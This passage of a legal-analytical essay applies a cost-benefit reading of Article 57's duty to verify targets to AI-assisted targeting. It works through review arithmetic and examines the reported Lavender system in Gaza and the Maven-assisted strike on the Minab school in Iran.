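Wolf proposes a test. A step to verify a target is feasible, and Article 57 therefore requires it, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military cost. The benefit is mainly the number of civilians the step saves from death or injury. The cost includes delay, staff, danger to the army's own troops and real targets that escape. (Wolf actually writes of the costs "of not taking" the step, but his argument makes sense only if he means the costs of taking it.)

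The test applies only to extra steps. An attack without the step must still be aimed at a military target and must not cause excessive civilian harm, however burdensome the step would have been.

### Applying the test to 1,000 proposals

In the earlier example, software proposed 900 real targets and 100 civilians. The first reviewer lost 0.75 real targets for each wrongful approval prevented, the second lost 1.8 and the third 4.2. Which of these reviews the law requires depends on how many targets may be lost to spare one civilian, and neither Article 57 nor Wolf gives a number. Suppose that sparing one civilian justifies losing up to three ordinary targets, and that every wrongful approval leads to a strike that kills one civilian. The law then requires the first two reviews but not the third.

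The table starts from the first review and changes one factor at a time.

| Factor | Change | Ordinary targets lost per civilian spared | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.75 | Duty to review |
| Share of wrong proposals | 10% to 1% | 8.25 | Weaker: no duty |
| Detection rate | 60% to 30% | 1.5 | Weaker, but the duty remains |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 5% to 25% | 3.75 | Weaker: no duty |
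| Civilians killed per wrongful strike | 1 to 5 | 0.15 | Stronger |
| How fleeting the targets are | None leave during the check; half leave | 5.9 | Weaker: no duty |
| Importance of each target | Ordinary to five times as important | 3.75 | Weaker: no duty |
| Available staff | Enough for all proposals; enough for half | 5.9 | Weaker: no duty, if the shortage is an excuse |

Each factor can also lower the number of targets lost per civilian spared. If 30% of the proposals are wrong, for example, that number is only about 0.2.

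When half of the targets leave during the check, the army misses those 450 and about 23 more that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The check spares 80 civilians, 50 because they have left and 30 because the reviewer recognises them. A staff shortage that keeps half of the proposals from reaching a reviewer produces the same figures if the army attacks only reviewed targets. The two cases differ legally because the army can fix a shortage by hiring reviewers, but it does not control when enemy launchers move.

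A target's importance matters only to the extent that the attacker might lose the chance to strike it by doing the check, so the sleeping commander's importance would not excuse attacking him before the translator arrived.

The factors can also offset each other. In the table, software that is wrong only 1% of the time does not require the extra step, at 8.25 targets per civilian. But if each wrongful strike would hit a home and kill five people, the figure falls to 1.65 and the step is required.

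### Why better software can remove the duty

On these assumptions, the law requires the first human review if more than about 2.7% of the proposals are wrong. An army could therefore drop that review if it replaced software that is wrong in 10% of its proposals with software that is wrong in 1%.

This isn't necessarily bad for civilians. The old software with the review led to 40 wrongful approvals per 1,000 proposals, while the new software without the review leads to 10. But if the new software also proposes five times as many targets, wrongful approvals rise from 40 to 50. Wolf's test weighs the benefits of each check against its drawbacks, so it doesn't limit the total number of civilians an army kills by mistake.

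The law can still require some checks when the software is good. The reviewer who watched drone footage caught 80% of wrong proposals and rejected only 2% of right ones. If the software were wrong 1% of the time, that reviewer would lose about 2.5 targets per civilian spared, which is within the limit of three. The law would then require this check if a drone was free, but it would no longer require someone to reread the phone records.

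An army cannot tell whether the law requires the extra review without measuring how often the system is wrong. Wolf treats that measurement as a precaution in its own right. A small test is too imprecise. If an army examines 100 proposals and finds two wrong, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, and the law requires the review at one end of that range but not at the other. The army also needs to know how often its reviewers catch wrong proposals and how often they reject correct ones, and no published experiment has established these rates for military analysts.

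Armies may be far from having such figures. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, Human Rights Watch warns that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. Simulations and field trials reveal only some of the ways a system can fail, and results from one war may not hold in another. Human Rights Watch concludes that a force cannot comply with the law if it does not understand its system well enough, and calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI.

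Wolf's test suggests the less drastic answer of continuing to review until there is good evidence that the review's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The reviews can help provide that evidence. If analysts thoroughly check 100 randomly chosen proposals out of 1,000, they directly protect only the few civilians among those 100, but they also learn roughly how many of the other 900 are likely to be wrong.

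### Can anyone weigh lives against targets?

The exchange rate of three targets to one civilian was invented, and many people would say that no such rate exists, since military advantage and human lives have no common unit.

Wolf does not claim that they do. In a footnote he explains that the two sides need not be "balanced" in the way the rule on incidental civilian harm requires. But anyone who takes both into account must eventually decide which prevails. Commanders already make a similar comparison when they judge whether an attack's expected civilian deaths would be excessive in relation to its military advantage.

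An exact rate is also not always needed to decide whether a step is required. If reasonable people put the acceptable loss anywhere from one to ten targets per civilian spared, they would all require the first review, which loses 0.75 targets per civilian, and none would require a check that lost 12. They would disagree about the second and third reviews.

In the disputed range, the attacker decides. Flanagan (2021) notes in *A Changing Standard of Feasibility* that Canada's military manual defines feasibility by "the honest judgement of responsible commanders". An honest commander may still undervalue civilians on the other side of the front line. Outsiders could at least ask for consistency. If a force accepts losing four targets to spare a civilian in one town, it needs a reason for refusing to lose one target to spare a civilian in the next.

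### Possible, or worth the cost?

A more basic objection is that "feasible" means possible, not worthwhile. If an army has the people, time and equipment for a check, the check is feasible, however many targets the army loses by doing it.

The drafting history partly supports this reading. Flanagan recounts that some delegations wanted feasibility to include whatever was relevant to the success of military operations. The Red Cross commentary objected that attackers might then neglect their humanitarian duties in the name of success, and it called for common sense and good faith. The commentary also says that the "reasonable precautions" Article 57 requires at sea and in the air are slightly less demanding than "all feasible precautions". If a reasonable attacker weighs a precaution's benefits against its drawbacks, then a duty to do everything feasible should require more than that.

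On the other hand, the accepted definition of "feasible" refers to both military and humanitarian considerations. It would hardly need to if the only question were whether the army could carry out the check. An article in Just Security therefore interprets the rule much as Wolf does, as requiring a precaution if the humanitarian reasons for it outweigh the military reasons against it.

The stricter reading also has no obvious stopping point. An army can usually add a fourth reviewer and then a fifth, even though the fourth would lose ten real targets for each error averted. If it took the duty literally, it would keep checking until it had almost no targets left, and states seem unlikely to have agreed to that.

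The balancing test fits the definition better, but the commentary's warning should limit which military considerations can count against an extra check. An attacker should be able to cite the risk that particular launchers will leave within ten minutes, because someone can examine and dispute that claim. A general claim that the campaign will be less successful could excuse the attacker from almost any check.

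### What a lost target is worth

So far the arithmetic has counted every real target that a reviewer rejects as a complete loss. This often overstates the attacker's loss, because someone may be able to reconsider the target the next day, as with the ammunition depot, or the army may have had no means of attacking it.

Suppose the army has 1,000 proposals but only enough aircraft for 300 strikes. If it picks 300 proposals at random without a review, it hits 270 real targets and 30 civilians. After the first review, 895 approved proposals remain, of which 855 are right. If the army picks 300 of those, it hits about 287 real targets and 13 civilians. That is 17 more real targets and 17 fewer civilians than without the review, even though the reviewer wrongly rejected 45 real targets. So when an army has more proposals than it can strike, a review can improve its military results, leaving aside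 the reviewers' time.

This doesn't hold for an army that has already struck most of its list, or for a crew hunting mobile launchers with bombs to spare. The count can even be too low, since a launcher that escapes may kill people in a city. Wolf describes the humanitarian benefit as how many fewer civilians are killed or injured with the precaution than without it. Taken literally, that means subtracting any civilians the escaped launcher kills from those the check saves. He doesn't discuss this case, and a commander who counted such deaths as both a humanitarian loss and a military cost would count them twice.

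The check's effect on the fighting and on civilians is therefore what matters, and it may be larger or smaller than one would expect from the wrongful rejection rate.

### A shortage the army created

Based on the last row of the table, a government appears able to reduce its legal obligations by cutting its number of analysts, which gives armies a convenient excuse for skipping the review. The law requires the review when there is enough staff and it loses 0.75 targets per civilian spared, but not when the staff is halved and the figure rises to 5.9.

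Part of the answer is to apply the test also to the decision, made months before the war, about how many reviewers to train. If the cost of training more was small compared with the protection they would give civilians, the state should have trained them. The legal scholar Kimberley Trapp, who argues for a duty to build up intelligence capacity, also holds that forces that could do more may not settle for the "lowest common denominator" of precautions just because their opponents have fewer resources.

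Some states have complained that this punishes advanced armies and might discourage them from buying better sensors. Flanagan finds that unpersuasive, since armies buy such equipment mainly because it helps them fight. The same applies to targeting software, since few armies would give up a system that finds targets five times as fast just because they had to hire people to check the targets.

The treaty provides less direct support for a duty to hire more analysts. Feasibility depends on the circumstances at the time, and Austria stated when it joined the Protocol that the information actually available when a commander decides is decisive. A duty officer with two analysts and 80 proposals can't train a third analyst that night, so the officer may have done everything feasible even though the state has not.

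Marguiles (2025) argues in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians includes systemic efforts to reduce harm, and lists inadequate training and institutions among the main obstacles. *“Mistakes” in War* argues that states, as well as individuals, are legally responsible for preventing certain mistakes. If so, the government could be in breach even if the understaffed officer is blameless. But no rule fixes the number of analysts a state must have, so a court would probably condemn a glaring shortage more readily than a modest one.

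### Deadlines the attacker sets

An army's own choices can also leave it short of time. Human Rights Watch argues that a party "should not be able to manufacture the very time pressure" it then uses as an excuse. If an army chooses a method of attack that leaves its analysts 20 seconds per target, it cannot use that limit to defend the lack of checks.

The principle is appealing because without it an army could weaken its duty by working faster. But Article 57 doesn't state it, and the definition of "feasible" refers to all the circumstances at the time, without distinguishing those the attacker created. Speed can also be a military advantage. An attacker may choose to open a war with hundreds of simultaneous strikes so that the enemy's air defences cannot react.

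It would be more convincing to count what the army would lose by slowing down and to ignore the deadline. Suppose a general wants to strike 500 buildings by dawn, eight hours from now, and has five reviewers. They can spend just under five minutes on each building. If they took ten minutes, they could check 240 and would leave 260 for the following night. If the 260 are depots and empty barracks, the army loses little by waiting a day, and the general should wait. If they include radars that would help shoot down the aircraft attacking the other 240, delay would put those aircraft at greater risk, and that counts even though the general chose the deadline.

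This approach rejects most urgency that an attacker creates for itself, without treating every fast operation as a breach. A quota of 1,000 decisions an hour doesn't count in itself, because missing it harms nobody, but the targets it covers count in proportion to their value and the chance that they will disappear. The argument about launchers still holds, because the urgency comes from the enemy crew, who decide when to drive away.

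The approach is open to abuse because the officers who want a fast campaign are usually also the ones who estimate the harm delay would do, and they may describe every depot as urgent. Human Rights Watch's stricter rule would be easier to enforce, at least where the army's own method was clearly the only reason for the hurry.

### Must an army spend the saved time on checks?

Software can also free up time. In the early American test, it saved analysts more than four hours per search, which they could spend on checks or on more searches.

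No rule obliges the army to spend the time AI saves on extra checks. Human Rights Watch doesn't claim that one exists, although it wants states to affirm that AI should not lower the standard of civilian protection. Under Wolf's test, an army may weigh a check against the military advantage it could have gained by using the same resources elsewhere, such as by spending the time searching for targets.

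But the time the software saves often weakens the excuse that checking is impractical. If the army already has more targets than it can strike, it loses almost nothing by having analysts check existing proposals instead of searching for more. If its analysts used to spend half an hour on each target and now spend one minute, the longer check was evidently practicable before the software arrived. The army would have to explain what had changed, and it might have a good answer, such as a measured fall in errors or an enemy that moves faster.

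The comparison can also apply to the choice of method. Wolf imagines an army that can classify people with a slow human process or with a faster one that uses software and makes more mistakes. Choosing the slow process would be a precaution, and the army would have to take it if the civilians saved outweighed the loss of speed. He adds that software need not be less accurate than people. If it is both faster and more accurate, the same test favours the software.

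### After the first mistakes

An army should revise its estimates as it learns the results of its attacks. Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, whom Flanagan quotes, write that feasibility "evolves through experience". In their view, a failed precaution may oblige the attacker to change its practice, though it does not make the past attack unlawful.

In the *Kupreškić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reasoned that repeated attacks, each in a grey area between lawful and unlawful, might be unlawful because of their cumulative effect. After the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission criticised Eritrea for not taking appropriate steps to prevent a recurrence after an attack missed its military targets.

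Lawyers disagree about whether one mistake is enough to show that a procedure is inadequate. The cautious view is that a few failures do not prove this if the procedure generally succeeds. Flanagan thinks even a single incident can count, and cites the White House's decision to restrict cluster bombs during the Kosovo campaign after a malfunction killed many civilians.

Both views make sense, because a mistake can be evidence about an error rate or about a cause. Suppose an army believes that 1% of its approved targets are wrong. If it investigates 50 strikes and finds one mistake, it has learned little about the rate, since a 1% error rate would produce at least one mistake in 50 about 40% of the time. If it finds five, its estimate is almost certainly too low, because a 1% rate would produce five or more in fewer than one in 5,000 samples of 50 strikes. But one mistake is enough to reveal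 a faulty fuse or a mistranslated phrase, and the army should fix that immediately.

Flanagan, then a law student, argues that the US-led coalition against Islamic State broke this duty to learn in Mosul and Raqqa in 2017. She cites an estimate that coalition attacks killed 5,805 civilians in Mosul between February and June. The human rights organisation Amnesty International put civilian deaths in Raqqa at about 1,600. Islamic State fighters forced families into crowded buildings, sometimes rigged the buildings with explosives, and mined the roads out. These acts were unlawful, but they did not release the coalition from its own duties.

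One strike in west Mosul hit a house that held about 104 civilians. A fighter had gone inside but left through the main gate an hour before the attack. A month earlier, an airstrike on a booby-trapped building had killed 105 civilians. A coalition general said that drones watched the fighting and that his forces spoke to Iraqi troops "minute by minute". But according to Flanagan, commanders prioritized using surveillance aircraft to confirm where friendly forces were rather than to look for civilians. The coalition also knew that hours of watching a building from above could miss people hiding in the basement.

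A school in Mansourah, near Raqqa, posed a similar problem. The coalition studied activity at the site and found no sign of civilians before striking it. Witnesses said that displaced families had lived there for a long time and that children played in the courtyard. Local informants, or perhaps better aerial surveillance, might have revealed their presence.

The total death tolls are weak evidence of poor verification, because they include people who died near lawful targets. In Raqqa, US forces fired at least 30,000 artillery rounds in four months, and many of the deaths resulted from the choice of inaccurate weapons in a crowded city. Flanagan also relies largely on Amnesty's investigations and other public accounts, which cannot establish everything the commanders knew. A US general maintained in late 2017 that the coalition's procedures were sound. The extra check also carried a risk,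 because moving a drone away from friendly troops could have exposed them to fire from their own side.

The two Mosul strikes are more persuasive than the totals. After the first, the coalition knew that a house with one visible fighter might contain a hundred civilians. In the table, avoiding a wrongful strike that kills one person justifies losing up to three targets. At the same rate, avoiding one that kills 100 justifies losing up to 300. Commanders therefore had a very strong reason to check each building again just before attacking, even if they had no new reason to think they were misidentifying more of them. That check might have required only another hour of watching the gate.

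The duty to learn from mistakes could be stricter when targeting software is involved. An analyst who misreads one message may read the next one correctly, but a program that mistranslates a phrase is likely to do so for everyone who uses that phrase. One confirmed mistake may therefore identify hundreds of other doubtful proposals, and rechecking those would take much less work than rechecking the whole list.

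If only known errors could make the duty to verify stricter, armies would have a reason not to investigate their strikes. Wolf's argument about measuring error rates suggests removing that incentive by treating the investigation of past strikes as a feasible precaution for the next attack. *“Mistakes” in War* examines the US military's own assessments of civilian casualties and finds that mistakes in its counterterrorism campaign were far more common than generally acknowledged. It attributes the repeated errors to a system that did too little to learn from them. Flanagan recommends visits to strike sites, interviews with witnesses and a central database that survives changes of staff.

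## What happened in Gaza and at Minab when checks were short?

In Gaza, an Israeli officer reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person software flagged as a target. At Minab, in southern Iran, American missiles hit a school that a US database still listed as a military site. The Israeli military disputes the Gaza account and the Pentagon has not published its investigation of the Minab strike, so much of the evidence in both cases comes from anonymous sources.

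### Lavender and the 20-second check

Six Israeli intelligence officers are the source of most public information about Lavender. Abraham (2024) reports in *‘Lavender’* that all six served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI that proposed targets. +972 Magazine (2024), which published the investigation with its partner Local Call, identified them only by initials.

By their account, the software marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, and listed as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024) reported that it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that people with high scores became potential targets. Its training data included data on some civil defence workers. If the army had labelled them as militants, the software would have learned to flag people who move and communicate like rescue workers.

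The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army let them adopt Lavender's list without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone. Despite knowing that about one name in ten was wrong, one officer spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the person was male. Some of the people wrongly listed had a loose connection to an armed group, and others had none.

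A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and sent an alert when they entered their homes. The army then bombed the house, usually at night, with the family inside. The officers said they did this because the men were easier to find at home.

Fortune said it could not verify the officers' claims. Longreads (2024) repeated the main figures and Democracy Now! interviewed Abraham about them, but all of this coverage relies on the same six people, so it doesn't make the figures more certain.

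If the figures are right, checking all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each took about 206 hours. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) places the 37,000 proposals in the first six weeks of the war, so one person working five hours a day could have checked them all in that time.

| Time per person | Total for 37,000 people | Reviewers needed over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
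| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 6,170 hours | 19 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 56 |

The last column assumes eight-hour days with no days off. In practice, an army would need more people, because names probably arrive in bursts and reviewers have to read Arabic and have access to secret files. But 19 people is few for a national army, so a staff shortage is unlikely to have ruled out a ten-minute check.

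An error share of 10% would mean about 3,700 people wrongly listed. Gaza had roughly two million residents, so the software would have wrongly flagged fewer than one civilian in 500, but one name in ten on a reviewer's screen would have been wrong. The true share also depends on who counts as a lawful target. The Red Cross considers members without a continuous combat function to be protected. By that standard, some junior members the officers regarded as correct proposals may also have been false positives.

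### What a male-or-female test can catch

Checking whether a proposed target was a woman took seconds. Because the armed groups had no known female operatives, the check could find software errors while rejecting almost no valid targets.

But every male civilian passes the test. It would not reveal that a target was a civil defence worker or a shopkeeper whose brother is a fighter. It would not reveal that he was a boy either, unless the reviewer also looked at his age. If a militant had given his old phone to his sister, the test might reveal the mistake, but not if he had given it to his brother.

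The detection rate therefore depends on what share of the wrongly listed people were women. If the software had picked civilians at random, about half would have been women, and the test would have cut the share of wrong proposals from 10% to about 5%. But software that learned from the records of male fighters probably flagged mostly men. If only one in ten of the 3,700 was a woman, the test would have removed 370 people and left 3,330, about 9% of the remaining names.

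The army could also have used the test to monitor the software, with no extra effort, by counting the women on the list. Each woman was a known mistake, so if women made up 3% of the names, at least 3% were wrong, and probably far more, since the software was more likely to mistake a man for a fighter.

A longer check might have caught many of the wrongly listed men. Suppose ten minutes with each file gave reviewers the rates in the earlier example, a detection rate of 60% and a wrongful rejection rate of 5%. They would have rejected 2,220 of the 3,700 people wrongly listed. That is 1,850 more than the male-or-female test would have rejected if one in ten of them was a woman. Reviewers would also have wrongly rejected about 1,665 real members, or 0.9 for each additional wrongful approval averted. The longer checks would have taken about 5,960 more hours, a little over three hours for each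 of those 1,850 people. Nobody knows whether reviewers would have done this well, but even at half the detection rate, the extra time would have been about eight hours for each additional person correctly rejected.

Fortune's account suggests that officers hurried because the list was very long and most of the people on it were of low importance. Their low importance also meant that the army had less to lose when a reviewer wrongly rejected someone.

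Under the reported procedure, the army put a man on the list before tracking him, so it could have checked whether he was a fighter before it began waiting for him to come home. Only confirming that he was in the house at the time of the strike was urgent. A commander could reply that Hamas had just killed about 1,200 people in Israel and that any fighter left alive might attack again, so working slowly through the list was dangerous. That is a good argument for hiring enough reviewers to keep up with the software, but it does little to justify a 20-second check.

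Checking that the target is male does even less to confirm where he is. Wolf notes that no public description explains which sensors or data "Where's Daddy?" uses. If Lavender was right about 90% of the people it listed, and "Where's Daddy?" was right 95% of the time that a person was at home, about 86% of strikes would find a member of an armed group in the house. In about one in seven strikes, the army would bomb a home without hitting a fighter it was looking for.

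Facial recognition might help to confirm who someone is. Andersin cites a New York Times report that Israel uses it in Gaza on footage from checkpoints and drones. He infers that it may also supply data to the targeting software. But a face match is only a probability, so the army has to choose a threshold for it too, and how well the matching works depends on the recording conditions.

### The Israeli military's account

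The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny using AI in this way. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), they said that they have no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. They called their information systems "merely tools for analysts" and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that attacking it is lawful and within the army's own restrictions.

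The IDF describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes their statement that it is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF told the Guardian that they strike only military targets and operatives, and follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. According to a text in the AI Incident Database, they have "outright" rejected the claim that they had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

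In June 2024 the IDF published a longer description of its process, which Andersin cites. According to the IDF, the intelligence comes from mapping and satellite data, intercepted signals, human informants and public sources, and a commander makes the final decision to attack.

These accounts overlap more than the denial suggests, since both describe software that combines data about suspected militants. In an earlier statement in November 2023, the IDF acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly, and Opinio Juris points out that the IDF does not appear to deny producing them on a large scale. Whether Lavender is a "system" or a "database" makes little difference to a civilian if an officer is given their name because of its output.

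The important disagreement is about what the officer did next. Abraham's sources recall no requirement to examine the intelligence, while the IDF say their rules required an independent examination every time. Both could be partly right if the rules existed but commanders relaxed them in the first weeks, or if some units followed them and others did not. Computer logs might settle this by showing how long each file stayed open and which documents the analyst read. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems, but that the available evidence suggests more concern with speed than accuracy.

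### Was a 20-second check lawful?

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the IDF uses in Gaza. It concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risks breaking the laws of war, including the rule that armies must distinguish civilians from military targets. Andersin thinks that facial recognition can help an army comply with the law in the right environment, but that commanders need to understand their software and take enough time to verify its proposals.

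According to Wolf, Israel replies that lawyers should look at the whole targeting process. On this view, if people verify every target just as they would have without AI, the software's errors need not lead to attacks on civilians.

This is a good argument if the verification happened. The reported 10% is the share of proposals that were wrong, and independent examinations would have caught some of those mistakes before anyone attacked. The legal question would then be how thorough the examinations were and how many mistakes they missed.

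If the officers' account is accurate, the argument fails, because the later check meant to correct the software's errors was missing. The 10% error rate alone would probably not make the attacks unlawful. A 90% chance that a man is a fighter easily meets Norway's standard of certainty and might meet the French and Spanish ones. But Article 57 also requires every feasible check, and reviewing each file for longer seems to have been feasible. The army had weeks, it would have needed a modest number of extra staff, and most of the targets were reportedly unimportant. A twenty-second check that someone is male could also hardly meet the Israeli Supreme Court's requirement of "most thoroughly verified" information.

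Bombing people at home strengthens the case for a longer check, because a mistake about one man may kill his whole family. It also raises the separate legal question of whether the expected deaths of his relatives and neighbours are excessive, which cannot be settled by checking his identity.

Wolf uses the reported facts to illustrate how the law would apply, without assuming they are true. That seems the right way to treat them for now.

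### How a school stayed on a target list

The basic facts of the Minab strike are better established. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school while it was in session. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian officials have given totals of 168 to 180.

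The fullest account of how the school became a target is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its main sources are officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and asked not to be named. They described a series of small failures, none of which would have caused the strike alone.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 new walls and entrances separated it from the base. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The US military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility.

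An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged a note about them in a system that was not connected to the main database, so planners who opened the site's file seven years later would not have seen it.

The planners also seem to have relied on old satellite images. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that the images were about seven years old and did not show the school. Images from 2018 do show it, however, so the ones the planners used may have been older or less detailed, or perhaps nobody recognised what they showed.

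A procedure for catching this kind of error already existed. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and officers who receive outdated information from it are expected to consult the agency that supplies satellite imagery before an attack. For some reason that check either did not happen or did not work.

Time was short because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Guard's navy was a high priority, and the Minab site went into Maven with its old classification. Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

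Before earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which included judging how each target fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven, which combines more than 150 streams of data, to do much of that work in several minutes. Staff had not necessarily spent the earlier hours verifying each building, and the officials did not say how long anyone spent on the school. In principle, planners could have used the time they saved to look at new pictures.

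Some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why. An analyst who believes that software has already checked the age of a file may see no need to look at the date, which is a form of automation bias. The analyst may then approve a target when neither the software nor a person has checked how old the intelligence is.

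Traditionally, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all handle a proposed target. Adding more people provides very little extra protection if they all rely on the same wrong label. A launch crew could follow its instructions perfectly and still destroy a school that the target file wrongly listed as a military site.

### The missing civilian-harm review

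After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Biden administration built up teams at the Pentagon to prevent harm to civilians. The teams map a target's civilian surroundings, assess whether civilians are likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of these units. Staff across several teams fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

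Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

The cuts alone would probably have made a full review impossible. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, which is roughly two working days for ten people or three weeks for one. But even a team of ten would not have helped if planners had never shown it the list.

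The officials were also unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. A specialist who relied on the same file and old pictures might also have missed the school, but one who mapped the surroundings from current sources would probably have found it, since it operated openly.

### What the investigators and governments have said

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had broken its duty to take every feasible step to check the target before hitting the school, according to the Los Angeles Times. The mission said this failure "went beyond negligence", which matters because a careless mistake can break the duty to take precautions without being a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.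 The mission's report also covers a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people on the same day. The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although some Pentagon staff knew within hours that an American strike had hit the school. President Trump at first blamed Iran without giving evidence. By early March a preliminary internal review had found that the US was probably responsible, and Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom. In July Trump told Fox News that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

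A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians". That may be true, but it doesn't address the UN mission's finding on verification, because an army can break its duty to verify while honestly believing that it is attacking a naval base. The White House responded to the UN report by accusing the UN Human Rights Council of having achieved nothing for human rights and saying that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

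Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. On the evidence so far, the first mistake was human. People had labelled the site years before, and nobody corrected the label. According to the New York Times, the US military's internal report also attributed the strike to human error. Gbele objects that this account separates the person who approved the target too neatly from the software that had selected and arranged the information. She adds that Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, but cites nothing that links Claude to this target.

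It is hard to tell how much difference Maven made. Old methods could produce the same kind of mistake, as when NATO bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade. The officials' account suggests that the software contributed by helping planners get through the list much faster and by leading some of them to expect a check it did not perform. Both claims come from anonymous officials, and the full investigation might confirm or correct them.

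That investigation has reportedly been almost complete for months. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold it until after the November midterms at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the work was continuing. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review.

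A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final Minab report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. The Pentagon could avoid the House deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished. The Democrats won both houses in November, which gives them the power to open their own inquiries, and The Times of Israel's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure* reports that they plan to investigate Hegseth and the war. News coverage up to the start of December mentions no release of the Minab report.

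### Which check would have caught the error?

The obvious check was to compare a recent satellite image with the description "Revolutionary Guard facility". The image would have shown a football pitch, painted walls and a boundary between the school and the base. Gbele, citing the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, notes that journalists identified the building as a school from public sources alone. They did so after the strike, when they knew where to look, but the planners also had the coordinates.

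Connecting the two computer systems would also have helped, because the 2019 note would then have appeared in the file. This would have taken more work than looking at one picture, but it might have exposed other outdated labels.

The school's purpose had been visible in satellite images for about eight years, so identifying it didn't require keeping a drone over Minab before the first strike. A drone there might have been dangerous or have warned the Iranians.

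Checking each of the 1,000 targets on the first day's list for ten minutes would have taken 21 analysts one eight-hour shift. Planners could have saved time by starting with sites that nobody had reassessed for several years. If 100 of the targets had files that old, a half-hour check of each would have taken seven analysts one shift.

A reviewer who checked targets against current pictures would occasionally reject a real one. Suppose that 2% of the buildings with old files have become civilian, and that the reviewer catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 2% of the real targets. The army would lose about 1.2 real targets for each wrongful strike averted. If a wrongful strike kills 100 people, as one on a full school can, the army would lose about one target for every 80 civilians spared. If only one building in 1,000 had become civilian, it would lose about one target for every four civilians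 spared. That is still well within the limit of three targets per civilian in the earlier example.

Those losses would rarely be permanent. Planners who had no time to look at the site could have left it off the first day's list and attacked the rest of the naval compound. If the site had really been a headquarters, the delay might have allowed its officers and equipment to disperse after the first explosions. But this was one building among more than 1,000 targets, and the administration had largely created the urgency itself by choosing the date and scale of the attack.

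The school's connection with the Guard does not change this. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand said that the pupils were the children of the Guard's naval personnel, and suggested that Iran was using them as human shields. If it was, Iran may have broken the law. But the children of sailors are still civilians, and their parents' jobs don't make a school a military target.

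### Uncertain people and an outdated building

In Gaza, the reported errors came from inference. Lavender classified men as members of armed groups based on signs that civilians can also show, so some of its proposals would have been wrong even if every record had been accurate and up to date. To catch these errors, reviewers needed other evidence about each man, which might also have been ambiguous. More careful checks would also have cleared some fighters by mistake.

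At Minab there was hardly any such trade-off. The planners had a wrong fact on file, and a single picture could have corrected it. Raising a threshold would not have helped, because the database did not mark the label as uncertain. Urging the reviewers to be more suspicious might not have helped either if they had looked only at the old file. They needed new information, which was already available and easy to get.

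A current picture would not always show whether a building is a military target. The IDF say that Hamas fights from schools and homes, and a picture of a school cannot rule out a command post in the basement. Rejecting every building that looks like a school would therefore miss some real targets in Gaza. At Minab, the planners did not know that the building was a working school, and the published accounts give no sign that anyone thought the Guard was hiding inside one.

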